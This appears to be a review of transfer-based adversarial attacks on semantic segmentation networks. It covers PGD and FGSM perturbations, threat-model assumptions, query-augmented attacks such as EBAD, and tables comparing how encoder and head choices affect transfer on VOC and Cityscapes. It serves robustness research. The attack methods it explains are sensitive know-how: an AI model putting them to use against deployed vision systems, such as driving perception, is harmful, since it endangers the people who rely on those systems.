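# Source and target models in the evaluation of adversarial attacks on image segmentation

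## Segmentation models, adversarial examples and transfer

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label, such as road, car or background, to every pixel of an image. Its uses include automated driving, robotics and medical imaging. An adversarial attack on a segmentation model alters the image, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model mislabels many pixels. Attackers seldom have access to the network they want to mislead, so researchers imitate that situation with two networks. They compute the alteration on one, the source model, and measure its effect on the other, the target model. Many papers call the source model the surrogate or substitute, and the target model the victim. The attack transfers if the altered image also causes errors in the target model's labels. How much such an experiment reveals about a network the attacker can't access depends on how researchers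 choose the two models, what they let the attacker know, and how they score the outcome.

### Segmentation networks

A segmentation network classifies each pixel of an image rather than the image as a whole. For an image of H by W pixels and a set of C classes, the network computes C scores at each pixel, converts them into probabilities, and assigns the pixel the most probable class. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, adapted existing image classifiers to segmentation by replacing the last layer with one that scores every class at every position of a coarse grid. An upsampling step then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

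Later networks mostly keep this division into two parts. The encoder, also called the backbone, extracts features, which are arrays of numbers describing what the image contains at each location, usually at reduced resolution. The segmentation head turns those features into a label for every pixel. Five designs come up again and again in the attack literature:

- FCN, the network of Long and colleagues, places a scoring layer and upsampling on top of a classifier such as VGG16.
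- PSPNet, which Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*, averages features over the whole image and over progressively smaller regions, so that the label of a pixel can depend on the scene around it.
- DeepLabV3, from *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* by Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017), uses filters that sample the feature map at spaced-out positions, with several spacings to capture objects of different sizes.
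- SegFormer has a Transformer (a network built on attention) as its encoder and a deliberately simple head; Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) described it in *SegFormer*.
- Mask2Former, by Cheng, Misra and colleagues (2021) in *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation*, handles semantic segmentation and two related tasks with one architecture.

Mask2Former predicts a fixed number of masks, each with its own class probabilities, including one for "no object", rather than classifying each pixel directly (*A Survey on Cell Nuclei Instance Segmentation and Classification*, 2024). Combining the masks gives one label per pixel, so researchers can score the output like that of any other segmentation model. An attack that uses per-pixel class scores must first compute them from the masks.

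Encoders and heads can usually be combined freely. Zhao and colleagues used the same PSPNet head with ResNet encoders of 50, 101, 152 and 269 layers, and each deeper encoder gave slightly better segmentation. The name "PSPNet" alone therefore does not identify a model, and papers on attacks usually name both parts, as in "PSPNet with ResNet-50". Two models with different names may share an encoder.

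### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image classification network and every sample they studied, they found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. Perturbations computed for a specific network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

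Without a limit on the alteration, an attacker could simply swap the image for another. Most work on segmentation caps the change to any single pixel value at a perturbation budget, written ε. Images commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the natural unit for ε is 1/255 of the range. A common budget is 8/255, which lets each red, green and blue value move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) limits most of its experiments to 16 steps, because people perceive such perturbations only as slight noise, if at all.

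*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers one explanation of why such small perturbations are enough. If a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the average size of a weight is m, then shifting every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by εmn. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε, and a colour image of 500 by 500 pixels has 750,000 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

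To find a perturbation for a segmentation model, the attacker solves a constrained maximisation. Park, Park and Shin (2025), in *FSPGD*, set out the usual form before proposing a different loss of their own. Let x be the clean image with values in [0, 1], y(u) the true class of pixel u, and p_s the probability that the source model assigns to a class:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u} -\log p_s\big(y(u)\mid x', u\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \;\; x' \in [0,1]^d$$

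The expression under the maximum is the mean per-pixel cross-entropy, which is large when the source model gives the true classes low probability. Because this loss averages over all pixels, a single perturbation has to work against thousands of classifications at once. The first constraint is the perturbation budget, and the second keeps x′ a valid image, where d is the number of values in the image. Neither the loss nor the constraints involve the target model.

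The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, approximates the solution in one step. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to find the direction that increases the loss for each pixel value, then moves each value by the full ε in that direction. This takes little computation, but the gradient is reliable only close to the original image, so a step of size ε may overshoot.

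Iterating the method gives a stronger attack. Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps instead of one large one, recomputed the gradient after each, and clipped any value more than ε from the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) identified this procedure with projected gradient descent (PGD), the name now in use, and started it from random points within the budget. Park and colleagues take 20 steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. Without clipping, these steps could add up to five times the budget.

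Mądry and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on the starting point. They restarted PGD 100,000 times for individual images from two small classification datasets, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture applies only to the model that supplies the gradients.

### Mean intersection over union

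The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, take the pixels that the model assigns to it and the pixels that truly belong to it. The intersection over union is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{|\text{predicted}_c \cap \text{true}_c|}{|\text{predicted}_c \cup \text{true}_c|}$$

The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes, including background if the dataset counts it as a class. Evaluators normally add up the pixel counts over all images in a dataset before computing each class's IoU.

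A 4 by 4 pixel image with two classes, road (R) and car (C), illustrates the arithmetic. The car fills the four pixels in the lower right corner. On the clean image, the model misses one car pixel. After the attack, it recognises only one car pixel and labels three road pixels as car.

```
True labels    Clean prediction    Attacked prediction
R R R R        R R R R             R R R R
R R R R        R R R R             R R C C
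R R C C        R R C C             R C C R
R R C C        R R C R             R R R R
```

| | IoU, car | IoU, road | mIoU | Pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3/4 = 75.0% | 12/13 = 92.3% | 83.7% | 15 of 16 |
| Attacked | 1/7 = 14.3% | 9/15 = 60.0% | 37.1% | 10 of 16 |

Five more pixels are wrong than before, just under a third of the image, but the mIoU has fallen by more than half. This is because car counts as much as road in the average, although it covers a quarter of the image, and each pixel that changes from one class to the other lowers both classes' scores. In tables of attack results, a lower mIoU means a stronger attack, and papers derive various measures of damage by comparing it with the score on the clean image.

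Most papers compute these scores on two datasets. PASCAL VOC 2012 contains everyday photographs with 21 classes: 20 object classes, such as dog, bus and person, and a background class. Its official training set has 1,464 images, which researchers commonly enlarge to 10,582 with additional annotations. Cityscapes contains street scenes taken from a car, with 19 classes, 2,975 training images and 500 validation images. Park and colleagues measured a clean mIoU of 80.22% on VOC and 64.62% on Cityscapes for PSPNet with ResNet-50, so an attacked mIoU of 50% would be a loss of about 30 points on VOC and about 15 on Cityscapes.

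### Where the idea of transfer comes from

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's architecture and weights and computes the perturbation on the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a source model, without using the target, and then applies it to the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and uses its outputs to adjust the perturbation. Transfer and query attacks are both black-box attacks, although papers differ on what else the attacker may know, such as the training data or the rough architecture.

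Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial example", also tested whether such examples transfer between networks. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half, and a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first, on the other half. Perturbations computed for the first network fooled it on every test image. The same perturbed images caused an error rate of 26.2% on the second network, which shared the first's training data, but only 5.9% on the third, where random noise of about the same strength caused 2.4%. When the researchers increased the perturbations' standard deviation from about 0.06 to 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Perturbations that always fooled the source network thus caused error rates from 5.9% to 98% on the other networks, depending on the training data,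 the architecture and the size of the perturbation.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) made transfer the main subject of *Transferability in Machine Learning* and showed that it also occurs beyond neural networks. They again used handwritten digits, crafting adversarial examples on several kinds of model and testing the other models on them. Depending on the source model, a decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, and a neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%.

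They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and reached misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. They first sent 800 queries to the target and trained the source model on the answers, then used the source model to compute the perturbations. The experiment therefore mixes transfer with querying, and its success rates do not measure what an attacker could achieve without any contact with the target.

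*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer for classification: an adversarial example transfers if it fools both the source model and the target model. In segmentation, a perturbation can spoil the labels in one part of an image and leave the rest intact, so transfer is a matter of degree, and researchers report the target model's mIoU.

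Work on segmentation began in earnest in 2017. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Cihang Xie, Jianyu Wang and colleagues treated every pixel as a separate classification target and assigned each one a wrong label to aim for. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), sums the gradients of all pixels that the model still labels correctly and uses the sum to change the image. It repeats this until no such pixels remain or it has run for 200 rounds. They believed theirs was the first systematic study, and cited two concurrent papers on Cityscapes, one showing that adversarial examples exist for segmentation and the other that a single perturbation can work across many images. They also tested their perturbations on networks other than the source and found that transfer was best between networks of the same architecture.

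## What it means that the target is inaccessible

Two black-box attackers can differ in what they know about the target. One might have the target's training images, know its architecture and see its output for any image. The other might know only that the target labels street scenes. An attack that works for the first may fail for the second, so a transfer result means little without its access assumption, which states what the attacker can and cannot see of the target.

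### The components of access

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, and *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) both describe an attacker's knowledge with four symbols: the training data D, the input features X, the type of model f, and the weights w. A white-box attacker knows all four. In the second work, a hat marks anything the attacker has to approximate, and the black-box attacker's knowledge is

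$$\hat{\kappa} = (\hat{D}, X, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$$

This attacker gathers substitute data, picks a type of model and trains it to get the source model. X has no hat because the attacker knows what kind of input the target takes, which for images means pixels.

Four symbols are too few for segmentation, where networks have separable parts and give an answer for every pixel. A fuller list has nine items:

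- Weights and gradients: an attacker who has them can compute the perturbation on the target itself.
- Architecture: the design of the network, including its segmentation head.
- Encoder: an attacker may know or guess this part alone, since many segmentation networks use one of a few public encoders, such as ResNet-50.
- Pretraining: developers often start an encoder from published weights that someone else trained on a large classification dataset. Two networks that began from the same file have related weights, even if the attacker never sees the target's final ones.
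- Training data: the images and annotations from which the target learned.
- Label set: the classes that the target can assign. An attacker who wants the target to label a road as a building has to know that it has both classes.
- Input size and preprocessing: how the target's software crops, resizes and rescales an image before the network receives it. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which can weaken a perturbation computed at another size.
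- Queries: whether the attacker can send images to the target before the final attack.
- Form of the answers: a label for each pixel, the scores of the few most probable classes, or the scores of all classes.

The table below shows which of these the attacker has under four common definitions. The white-box and transfer columns follow *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, and the grey-box and query columns follow *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision systems. "Open" marks items the definition leaves unspecified.

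| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box, with queries | Black-box, transfer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | yes | no | no | no |
| Architecture | yes | sometimes | no | no |
| Encoder | yes | sometimes | no | no |
| Pretraining | open | open | open | open |
| Training data | yes | sometimes similar data | no | no |
| Label set | yes | open | visible in the answers | open |
| Input size and preprocessing | yes | open | open | pixels as input, rest open |
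| Queries | unnecessary | open | yes | no |
| Form of the answers | everything | open | open | none |

In segmentation experiments, researchers mostly settle the open items in the attacker's favour by giving the source and target the same label set and usually the same training images. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* defines an attacker with similar training data but no weights as grey-box. Many experiments described as black-box would therefore count as grey-box under that definition.

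An attacker may never be completely ignorant of the target. *Wild Patterns* describes "zero-knowledge" attackers, who learn about the target only by querying it, but acknowledges that even they effectively know something about the training data. For example, someone attacking a network for road scenes can safely assume that it was trained on road scenes.

### Access through data

Training data deserves closer attention because an attacker can benefit from it without having it. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what they assume about the attacker. Their classification has four dimensions:

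- whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final adversarial image;
- how much the target reveals in reply: only the predicted label, the scores of the top k classes, or the scores of all classes;
- how far the attacker's data overlap with the target's training data, in images and in labels: not at all, partly or completely;
- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

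Overlap here means overlap between the distributions that the images come from. An attacker has complete overlap when using either the target's own training images or new images from the same distribution with the same labels.

Many attackers download a trained model as their source instead of training one. Suya and colleagues classify such an attacker by the data the downloaded model was trained on. Suppose someone uses a downloaded PSPNet trained on Cityscapes to attack a DeepLabV3 also trained on Cityscapes. Even if the attacker has never seen a Cityscapes image, the attack counts as complete overlap because both models learned from the same images and classes. If a carmaker had trained the target on its own recordings with partly different classes, the overlap would be only partial.

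Suya and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers in which attacks became significantly less successful once the source's and target's data no longer overlapped closely. They classify attacks along four dimensions, which give 24 combinations, and found no attacks for 12 of them. These 12 include every combination in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlap only partly, or not at all, with the target's. They consider this perhaps the most relevant situation in practice, because an attacker can easily collect somewhat similar images from the internet but can rarely sample from a company's private training data. Most of the transfer attacks they reviewed assume complete overlap.

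### Three written threat models

Papers on segmentation attacks usually devote a sentence or two to the attacker's access to the target. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts attacks from image classification to segmentation and combines several of them. FSPGD (Park and colleagues) disturbs the source model's intermediate features instead of its output. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) computes the perturbation on many partly masked copies of the image, so that it depends less on how the source model uses context. All three papers call the target a black box or describe their attacks as working without access to it.

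| | He and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker lacks | the target's weights | the target's parameters and gradients | any information about the target or its training data |
| What the attacker has | a source model with known weights | a source model, possibly "trained on similar data" | a source model that "closely resembles the target model" |
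| Queries | not mentioned | none | none, by implication |
| Datasets in the experiments | VOC and Cityscapes | VOC and Cityscapes | VOC and Cityscapes |

He and colleagues make the narrowest claim, that the attacker lacks the target's weights, and their experiment fits it. They trained the source and target models themselves, either all on the enlarged VOC training set or all on Cityscapes. The VOC models learned from crops of 513 by 513 pixels and were tested at the same size. The attacker therefore has the target's training data, classes and input size.

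Transfer attacks can also be useful when the target is accessible. Computing a perturbation on a very large network takes a lot of computation, so an attacker might use a smaller one instead. In a preliminary test on Segment Anything, a promptable model that outlines whatever object a user points to, perturbations computed on the smallest version (86 million parameters) also caused errors in the larger versions (307 and 632 million). This test measures how well perturbations transfer between sizes of one model family, and it provides little evidence about attackers who lack access to the target.

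Park and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access the target's parameters or gradients or interact with it, but they do not specify whether the attacker knows its architecture or training data. To explain why the attack should transfer, they argue that if a perturbation moves the source model's features far enough from those of the clean image, other models "trained on the same data distribution" are less likely to treat the image as clean. This argument assumes that the source and target share a data distribution, an assumption missing from their formal threat model. They are more careful about preprocessing, and by default run each model with the standard resolution and preprocessing of its public implementation.

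Song and colleagues make the strictest assumption, and it is the hardest to make sense of. They write that the attacker knows nothing about the target or its training data, but in the next sentence the attacker builds a source model that closely resembles the target. Without any information, the attacker could neither aim for a resemblance nor check for one. Read charitably, they mean that the attacker guesses that any standard segmentation network will do, because most of them resemble one another. In that case the resemblance comes from how similar segmentation networks generally are, and the experiment should include targets for which the guess is wrong.

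Their experiment contains few such targets. They combined four designs (FCN, PSPNet, DeepLabV1 and DeepLabV3+) with three encoders (MobileNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101), and used each of the 12 resulting networks to attack all 12 on both datasets, which gives 288 pairs. In 24 of them, source and target are the same network, so the attack is white-box. In another 72, source and target share an encoder, which tends to make transfer easier. For the comparison with other attacks, the researchers chose sources and targets with different encoders.

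Song and colleagues do not state which images they used for training, but their results leave little doubt that sources and targets learned from the same datasets. All 12 networks reach a clean mIoU of at least 52% on VOC and at least 56% on Cityscapes. A network can only do this if it has learned the dataset's classes from suitable annotated images, and the VOC and Cityscapes training sets are the obvious source of such images. Suya and colleagues would classify this as complete overlap without queries, the same setting as in He and colleagues. The written assumption rules out information about the training data, but the experiments do not enforce this.

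In the formulas of all three papers, the attacker also has the advantage of knowing the true label of each pixel. The loss that the attacker maximises compares the source model's output with these labels or uses them in some other way. FSPGD's own loss is an exception because it compares features, but the baselines that Park and colleagues describe need the labels. Researchers have them because VOC and Cityscapes are annotated. An attacker with a new photograph would have to label it by hand or use the source model's prediction on the clean image, which contains some errors.

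### Queries as the other meaning of "black-box"

In much of the literature, a black-box attacker can query the target but can't see its internals. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* defines such an attacker as one who knows the inputs and the corresponding outputs. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* uses the same term for an attacker who can't query the target at all, and calls this the most realistic assumption. Results described as black-box can therefore come from experiments with or without query access, which test different things.

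Query attacks on classifiers work in two main ways. Some estimate the target's gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. Others try random changes and keep those that help. How well either works depends on what the target returns. Suya and colleagues report that the best attack using only predicted labels succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks using all the scores almost always succeeded within the same limit.

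A segmentation network reveals much more per query than a classifier. For an image of 512 by 1,024 pixels, the label map alone contains about 524,000 labels. If the target returns scores for 19 classes at every pixel, one response contains nearly 10 million numbers. The attacker can see which regions of the prediction have changed and which have not, whereas a classifier's label shows only whether the whole image has crossed a decision boundary.

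Queries and source models also work well together, in what Suya and colleagues call hybrid attacks. They tested a simple one that first computed perturbations on four source models, then ran a query attack, the Square Attack, only on the images for which transfer had failed. The Square Attack alone needed 2,317 queries on average to succeed on every image, while the combination needed 117. A more elaborate attack that used the same four source models took 1,242 queries and succeeded on only 97.7% of images.

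An attacker can also use queries to find out the other items on the list. Some methods identify the target's family of architectures from its outputs, and others train a copy of the target on those outputs. The experiment by Papernot and colleagues on Amazon's and Google's classifiers was an early example of copying. Copying can take many queries, and Suya and colleagues cite a method that needs at least 4 million for a model trained on a standard dataset of tiny images.

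The main example of a hybrid attack on segmentation is EBAD. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) presented it in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* and believed it was the first query-based attack on semantic segmentation. Later papers describe it in incompatible ways. Song and colleagues write that EBAD weights several source models and works "without target model access", while according to He and colleagues, it optimises those weights on the target. Each description fits one part of the method.

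The attack uses N source models and minimises a weighted sum of their losses, with weights α₁ to α_N. (The losses here measure the distance from the output the attacker wants, so lower is better for the attacker.) The first part, weight balancing, prevents any one model from dominating the sum. If L_i is the loss of source model i on the image, its weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{L_i}$$

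so that every product α_iL_i starts at the same value, the average loss. All these losses come from models that the attacker holds, and the target plays no part. Balancing matters most in object detection, where one detector's loss was nearly 60 times another's. The segmentation models all use cross-entropy and have losses of similar size, so balancing changes less there.

The second part, weight optimisation, does need the target. The attacker computes a perturbed image with the current weights and sends it to the target. If the attack has not succeeded, the attacker raises or lowers one weight by a fixed step, computes a new image, and keeps whichever value gives the lowest loss on the target before moving on to the next weight. Cai and colleagues count each test on the target as a query and allow 20 per image for segmentation. They report results with this part (Q = 20) and without it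 (Q = 0).

The table shows both for Cityscapes, with a budget of 8/255. In the untargeted attack, the attacker has six source models, and any wrong label counts as success. In the targeted attack, the attacker has five and tries to change the largest class in the image, often road or building, to another chosen class. The last two columns give the share of that region's pixels that received the chosen class.

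| Target model | Clean mIoU | mIoU, no queries | mIoU, 20 queries | Chosen class, no queries | Chosen class, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 77.92% | 3.62% | 0.90% | 52.24% | 92.91% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 78.28% | 4.91% | 1.55% | 23.88% | 69.09% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 79.12% | 4.02% | 0.94% | 51.75% | 88.95% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 77.12% | 4.84% | 1.09% | 16.08% | 69.65% |

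Without queries, the untargeted attack already destroys almost all of the segmentation, so 20 queries can add little. They help the targeted attack much more, raising the share of pixels with the chosen class from 16% to 70% for DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101. On VOC, queries also help the untargeted attack, though by a smaller margin, lowering the mIoU of PSPNet with ResNet-101 from 24.28% to 18.07%.

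EBAD is a transfer attack unless it uses weight optimisation, which makes it a query attack. The best results in the paper's summary, an mIoU of 0.9% to 1.55%, come from the version with queries. Song and colleagues use EBAD as their strongest competitor but do not state whether they let it query the target.

Even the version without queries assumes a good deal about the target. Its source models all have ResNet-50 encoders, like two of the four targets, and Cai and colleagues chose sources and targets from the same public collection of models for the same datasets. In the version with queries, the attacker also needs the probability the target assigns to the relevant class at every pixel, in order to compute the cross-entropy loss on the target. A service that returned only a label map wouldn't provide this, and the attacker would have to use a cruder measure, such as the number of pixels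 that have changed class.

### Whether real attackers face such targets

Attackers cannot query some systems at all. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware to get past a victim's detection software and can't run that software beforehand. An attacker may also be unable to query a segmentation network in a car if its label maps go only to the planning software. If the target is a public service, its operator can limit, charge for or log queries, and an attacker may not want to arouse suspicion by sending thousands of nearly identical images.

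Limits on queries protect targets less than they used to. In a comparison on object detection, Cai and colleagues list two earlier attacks that took 1,837 and 3,500 queries, while theirs took 10. An operator who would notice thousands of queries might well miss 10 or 20. Assuming no queries is easier to justify when the target never returns its output to outsiders, or returns too little of it to help an attacker.

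Park and colleagues defend the other half of the assumption, that the weights are secret, by arguing that attackers rarely have detailed knowledge of deployed models. Companies often do keep their weights private, but Cai and colleagues took their targets from MMSegmentation, a public toolbox that provides trained weights. An attacker could download those same networks and run a white-box attack. If a company deploys one of them unchanged, the danger is greater than the transfer result indicates.

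The public models therefore stand in for private ones. They may be quite good substitutes in architecture, since an attacker has a fair chance of guessing the encoder if a company builds on a public one. They are worse substitutes in data. If a company trains on its own images with its own classes, its model overlaps only partly with any public source model, and a result obtained within Cityscapes may overstate the danger to it. Suya and colleagues add that attackers may not find suitable pretrained models at all for anything other than ordinary images, especially in security-critical areas.

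Segmentation experiments rarely use different datasets for the source and target models, for a practical reason. He and colleagues note that segmentation models cannot generalise to datasets with different categories, so they trained one set of models for VOC and another for Cityscapes. A model that was never trained on the class "rider" can't predict it correctly, with or without an attack. Using one dataset for both source and target makes the mIoU easy to compute, but it also gives the attacker the target's label set and, in most cases, its training images.

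## How source and target models are paired

In segmentation experiments, the source and target are usually trained on the same dataset, so they differ mainly in the network, such as its encoder, segmentation head, starting weights or input size. An attack's effect on the target depends heavily on which of these differ, and the same attack can ruin one target's segmentation but barely affect another's. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers who tested different pairs reached opposite conclusions about whether attacks on segmentation transfer at all.

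### The source-target table

A transfer experiment begins with K segmentation models, which the researchers train or download. Downloaded models need checking. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, used public models where they could, but retrained PSPNet and DeepLabV2 for VOC because the public versions had already learned from the validation images. The researchers measure each model's clean mIoU and then work through the models:

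1. They take one model as the source and compute a perturbed copy of every validation image on it.
2. They run all K models on these copies and record the mIoU of each.
3. They repeat both steps with the next model as the source, until every model has had its turn.

The results fill a table with one row per source model and one column per target model. With 12 models and the 1,449 validation images of VOC, the evaluation produces 17,388 perturbed images, and all 12 models segment each of them.

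He and colleagues did this with three models on VOC. The table gives the mIoU in percent after a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. The clean scores are calculated from the relative drops they report (the loss in mIoU divided by the clean mIoU).

| Source model | Target: DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | Target: DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | Target: FCN, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 75.2 | 77.9 | 65.1 |
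| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 9.4 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 35.6 | 10.0 | 56.7 |
| FCN, VGG16 | 19.9 | 29.8 | 3.1 |

The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same model, contain the white-box results (9.4, 10.0 and 3.1). The other six cells contain transfer results. In general, K models give K white-box results and K² − K transfer results.

Comparing cells down a column is safer than comparing them along a row. All cells in a column have the same target and clean score, so any difference comes from the source. Along a row, the targets also differ in their clean scores and in how easily any attack breaks them. In the first column, FCN is a better source than DeepLabV3+ for attacking DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50, although both DeepLab models have ResNet encoders and similar heads.

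The diagonal cell, where the source is the target itself, often does not have the lowest mIoU in its column. On VOC, Song and colleagues found that PSPNet with ResNet-50 kept an mIoU of 5.18% on adversarial images computed on itself, but only 1.68% on those computed on FCN with the same encoder. In 8 of the 12 columns of their VOC grid, some other source lowered mIoU more than the target itself did, and each time that source shared the target's encoder. Their attack, SegTrans, is built for transfer, which may weaken it on the source. A white-box result therefore shows how well one particular attack did with full access to the target, and a better attack might have lowered mIoU further.

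### Encoder and head

A source and a target can share an encoder, a head, both or neither. Testing which part matters more requires a source with targets for all four cases. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) attacked six targets from three sources in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, and their results for one source, PSPNet with ResNet-50, include all four cases. The table gives the mIoU in percent under an iterative attack with a budget of 0.03, or roughly 8/255.

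| Target model | Shared with the source | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | encoder and head | 78.55 | 5.09 | 64.9 | 3.43 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | encoder | 78.17 | 6.57 | 63.5 | 5.05 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | head | 79.11 | 37.06 | 63.01 | 24.18 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | neither | 80.55 | 38.98 | 62.8 | 25.74 |

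Replacing the head weakens the attack by about 1.5 points on either dataset, while replacing the encoder weakens it by 32 points on VOC and 21 on Cityscapes. If the encoder is already different, replacing the head as well has little effect.

The grid from Song and colleagues, with four heads and three encoders, provides a much larger test. Its caption describes the entries as mIoU under attack, but they must be drops in mIoU, since otherwise models would be almost unharmed by perturbations computed on themselves. For example, PSPNet with ResNet-50 has a clean mIoU of 71.54% on VOC and loses the following number of points, depending on the source:

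| Source head | Source encoder: MobileNet | Source encoder: ResNet-50 | Source encoder: ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 43.14 | 69.86 | 62.55 |
| PSPNet | 39.59 | 66.36 | 46.24 |
| DeepLabV1 | 44.88 | 69.81 | 60.36 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 31.31 | 64.34 | 60.21 |

Attacks from all four source models with a ResNet-50 encoder lower the target's score by at least 64 points, while attacks from sources with a MobileNet encoder lower it by at most 45. Sharing the target's PSPNet head doesn't make a source's attacks more effective. With every encoder, attacks from PSPNet sources lower the score less than attacks from FCN or DeepLabV1 sources.

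The same pattern holds across the grid. Sorting all 144 cells for each dataset by what source and target have in common, and averaging the drops, gives:

| Source and target share | Cells per dataset | Mean drop, VOC | Mean drop, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and head (same model) | 12 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| Encoder only | 36 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| Head only | 24 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Neither | 72 | 43.8 | 47.5 |

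The 12 models have a mean clean mIoU of 65.1% on VOC and 59.7% on Cityscapes. Every target appears equally often in each group, so the group averages are comparable. When the source and target share an encoder, the drop is larger by about 16 points on VOC and 11 on Cityscapes. Sharing a head adds less than 1 point on VOC and nothing on Cityscapes.

Song and colleagues conclude from the grid that the choice of source has little impact. That is roughly true of the choice of head, especially on Cityscapes, but not of the encoder. On VOC, PSPNet with ResNet-50 loses from 31 to 70 points depending on the source.

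The head affects how good a network is as a source, whatever the target. On VOC, sources with the simpler heads, FCN and DeepLabV1, cause a mean drop of about 53 points, while those with PSPNet and DeepLabV3+ cause 46 and 47. In Gu and colleagues' tests on VOC, PSPNet with ResNet-101 kept an mIoU of 37.06% when the source was PSPNet with ResNet-50, but only 22.01% when it was DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50, so the source with the same head as the target gave the weaker attack. In both works, these differences nearly disappear on Cityscapes.

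A plausible reason the encoder matters is that the head receives only the encoder's features, so a perturbation that corrupts them corrupts the input to any head. But networks that share an encoder design often also start from the same published weights. These experiments do not separate the two factors, so the advantage may come partly from the shared starting weights.

### ResNet-50 and ResNet-101

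In their evaluation of FSPGD, Park and colleagues take the obvious precaution of never pairing a source and target that have the same encoder. This excludes the easiest transfer pairs, but ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 still count as different encoders, although they belong to the same family and are built from the same kind of block, which ResNet-101 repeats more often.

The grid gives an estimate of how much they differ in practice. The table averages the grid's drops by encoder across all combinations of heads, and it includes the white-box cells.

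| Dataset | Target encoder | Mean clean mIoU | Drop, MobileNet sources | Drop, ResNet-50 sources | Drop, ResNet-101 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | MobileNet | 60.9 | 56.7 | 44.4 | 41.8 |
| VOC | ResNet-50 | 65.2 | 36.4 | 61.0 | 51.4 |
| VOC | ResNet-101 | 69.1 | 33.8 | 55.9 | 63.9 |
| Cityscapes | MobileNet | 57.9 | 57.1 | 41.4 | 38.6 |
| Cityscapes | ResNet-50 | 59.8 | 50.1 | 58.6 | 52.8 |
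| Cityscapes | ResNet-101 | 61.4 | 47.3 | 54.5 | 60.3 |

On VOC, attacks are much stronger when the source encoder is from the same family as the target's. A target with ResNet-101 loses 63.9 points to sources with its own encoder, 55.9 to ResNet-50 sources and 33.8 to MobileNet sources. On Cityscapes, a source from the same family hardly helps, since targets with ResNet-50 lose 52.8 points to ResNet-101 sources and 50.1 to MobileNet sources.

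Gu and colleagues' results suggest the same. One of their targets used VGG16, an older encoder without the skip connections typical of ResNets. When the source was PSPNet with ResNet-50, PSPNet with ResNet-101 lost 53% of its clean mIoU on VOC, and FCN with VGG16 lost 36%. On Cityscapes, the losses were 62% and 59%. The comparison is imperfect because the FCN target also has a different head and may be easier or harder to attack in general.

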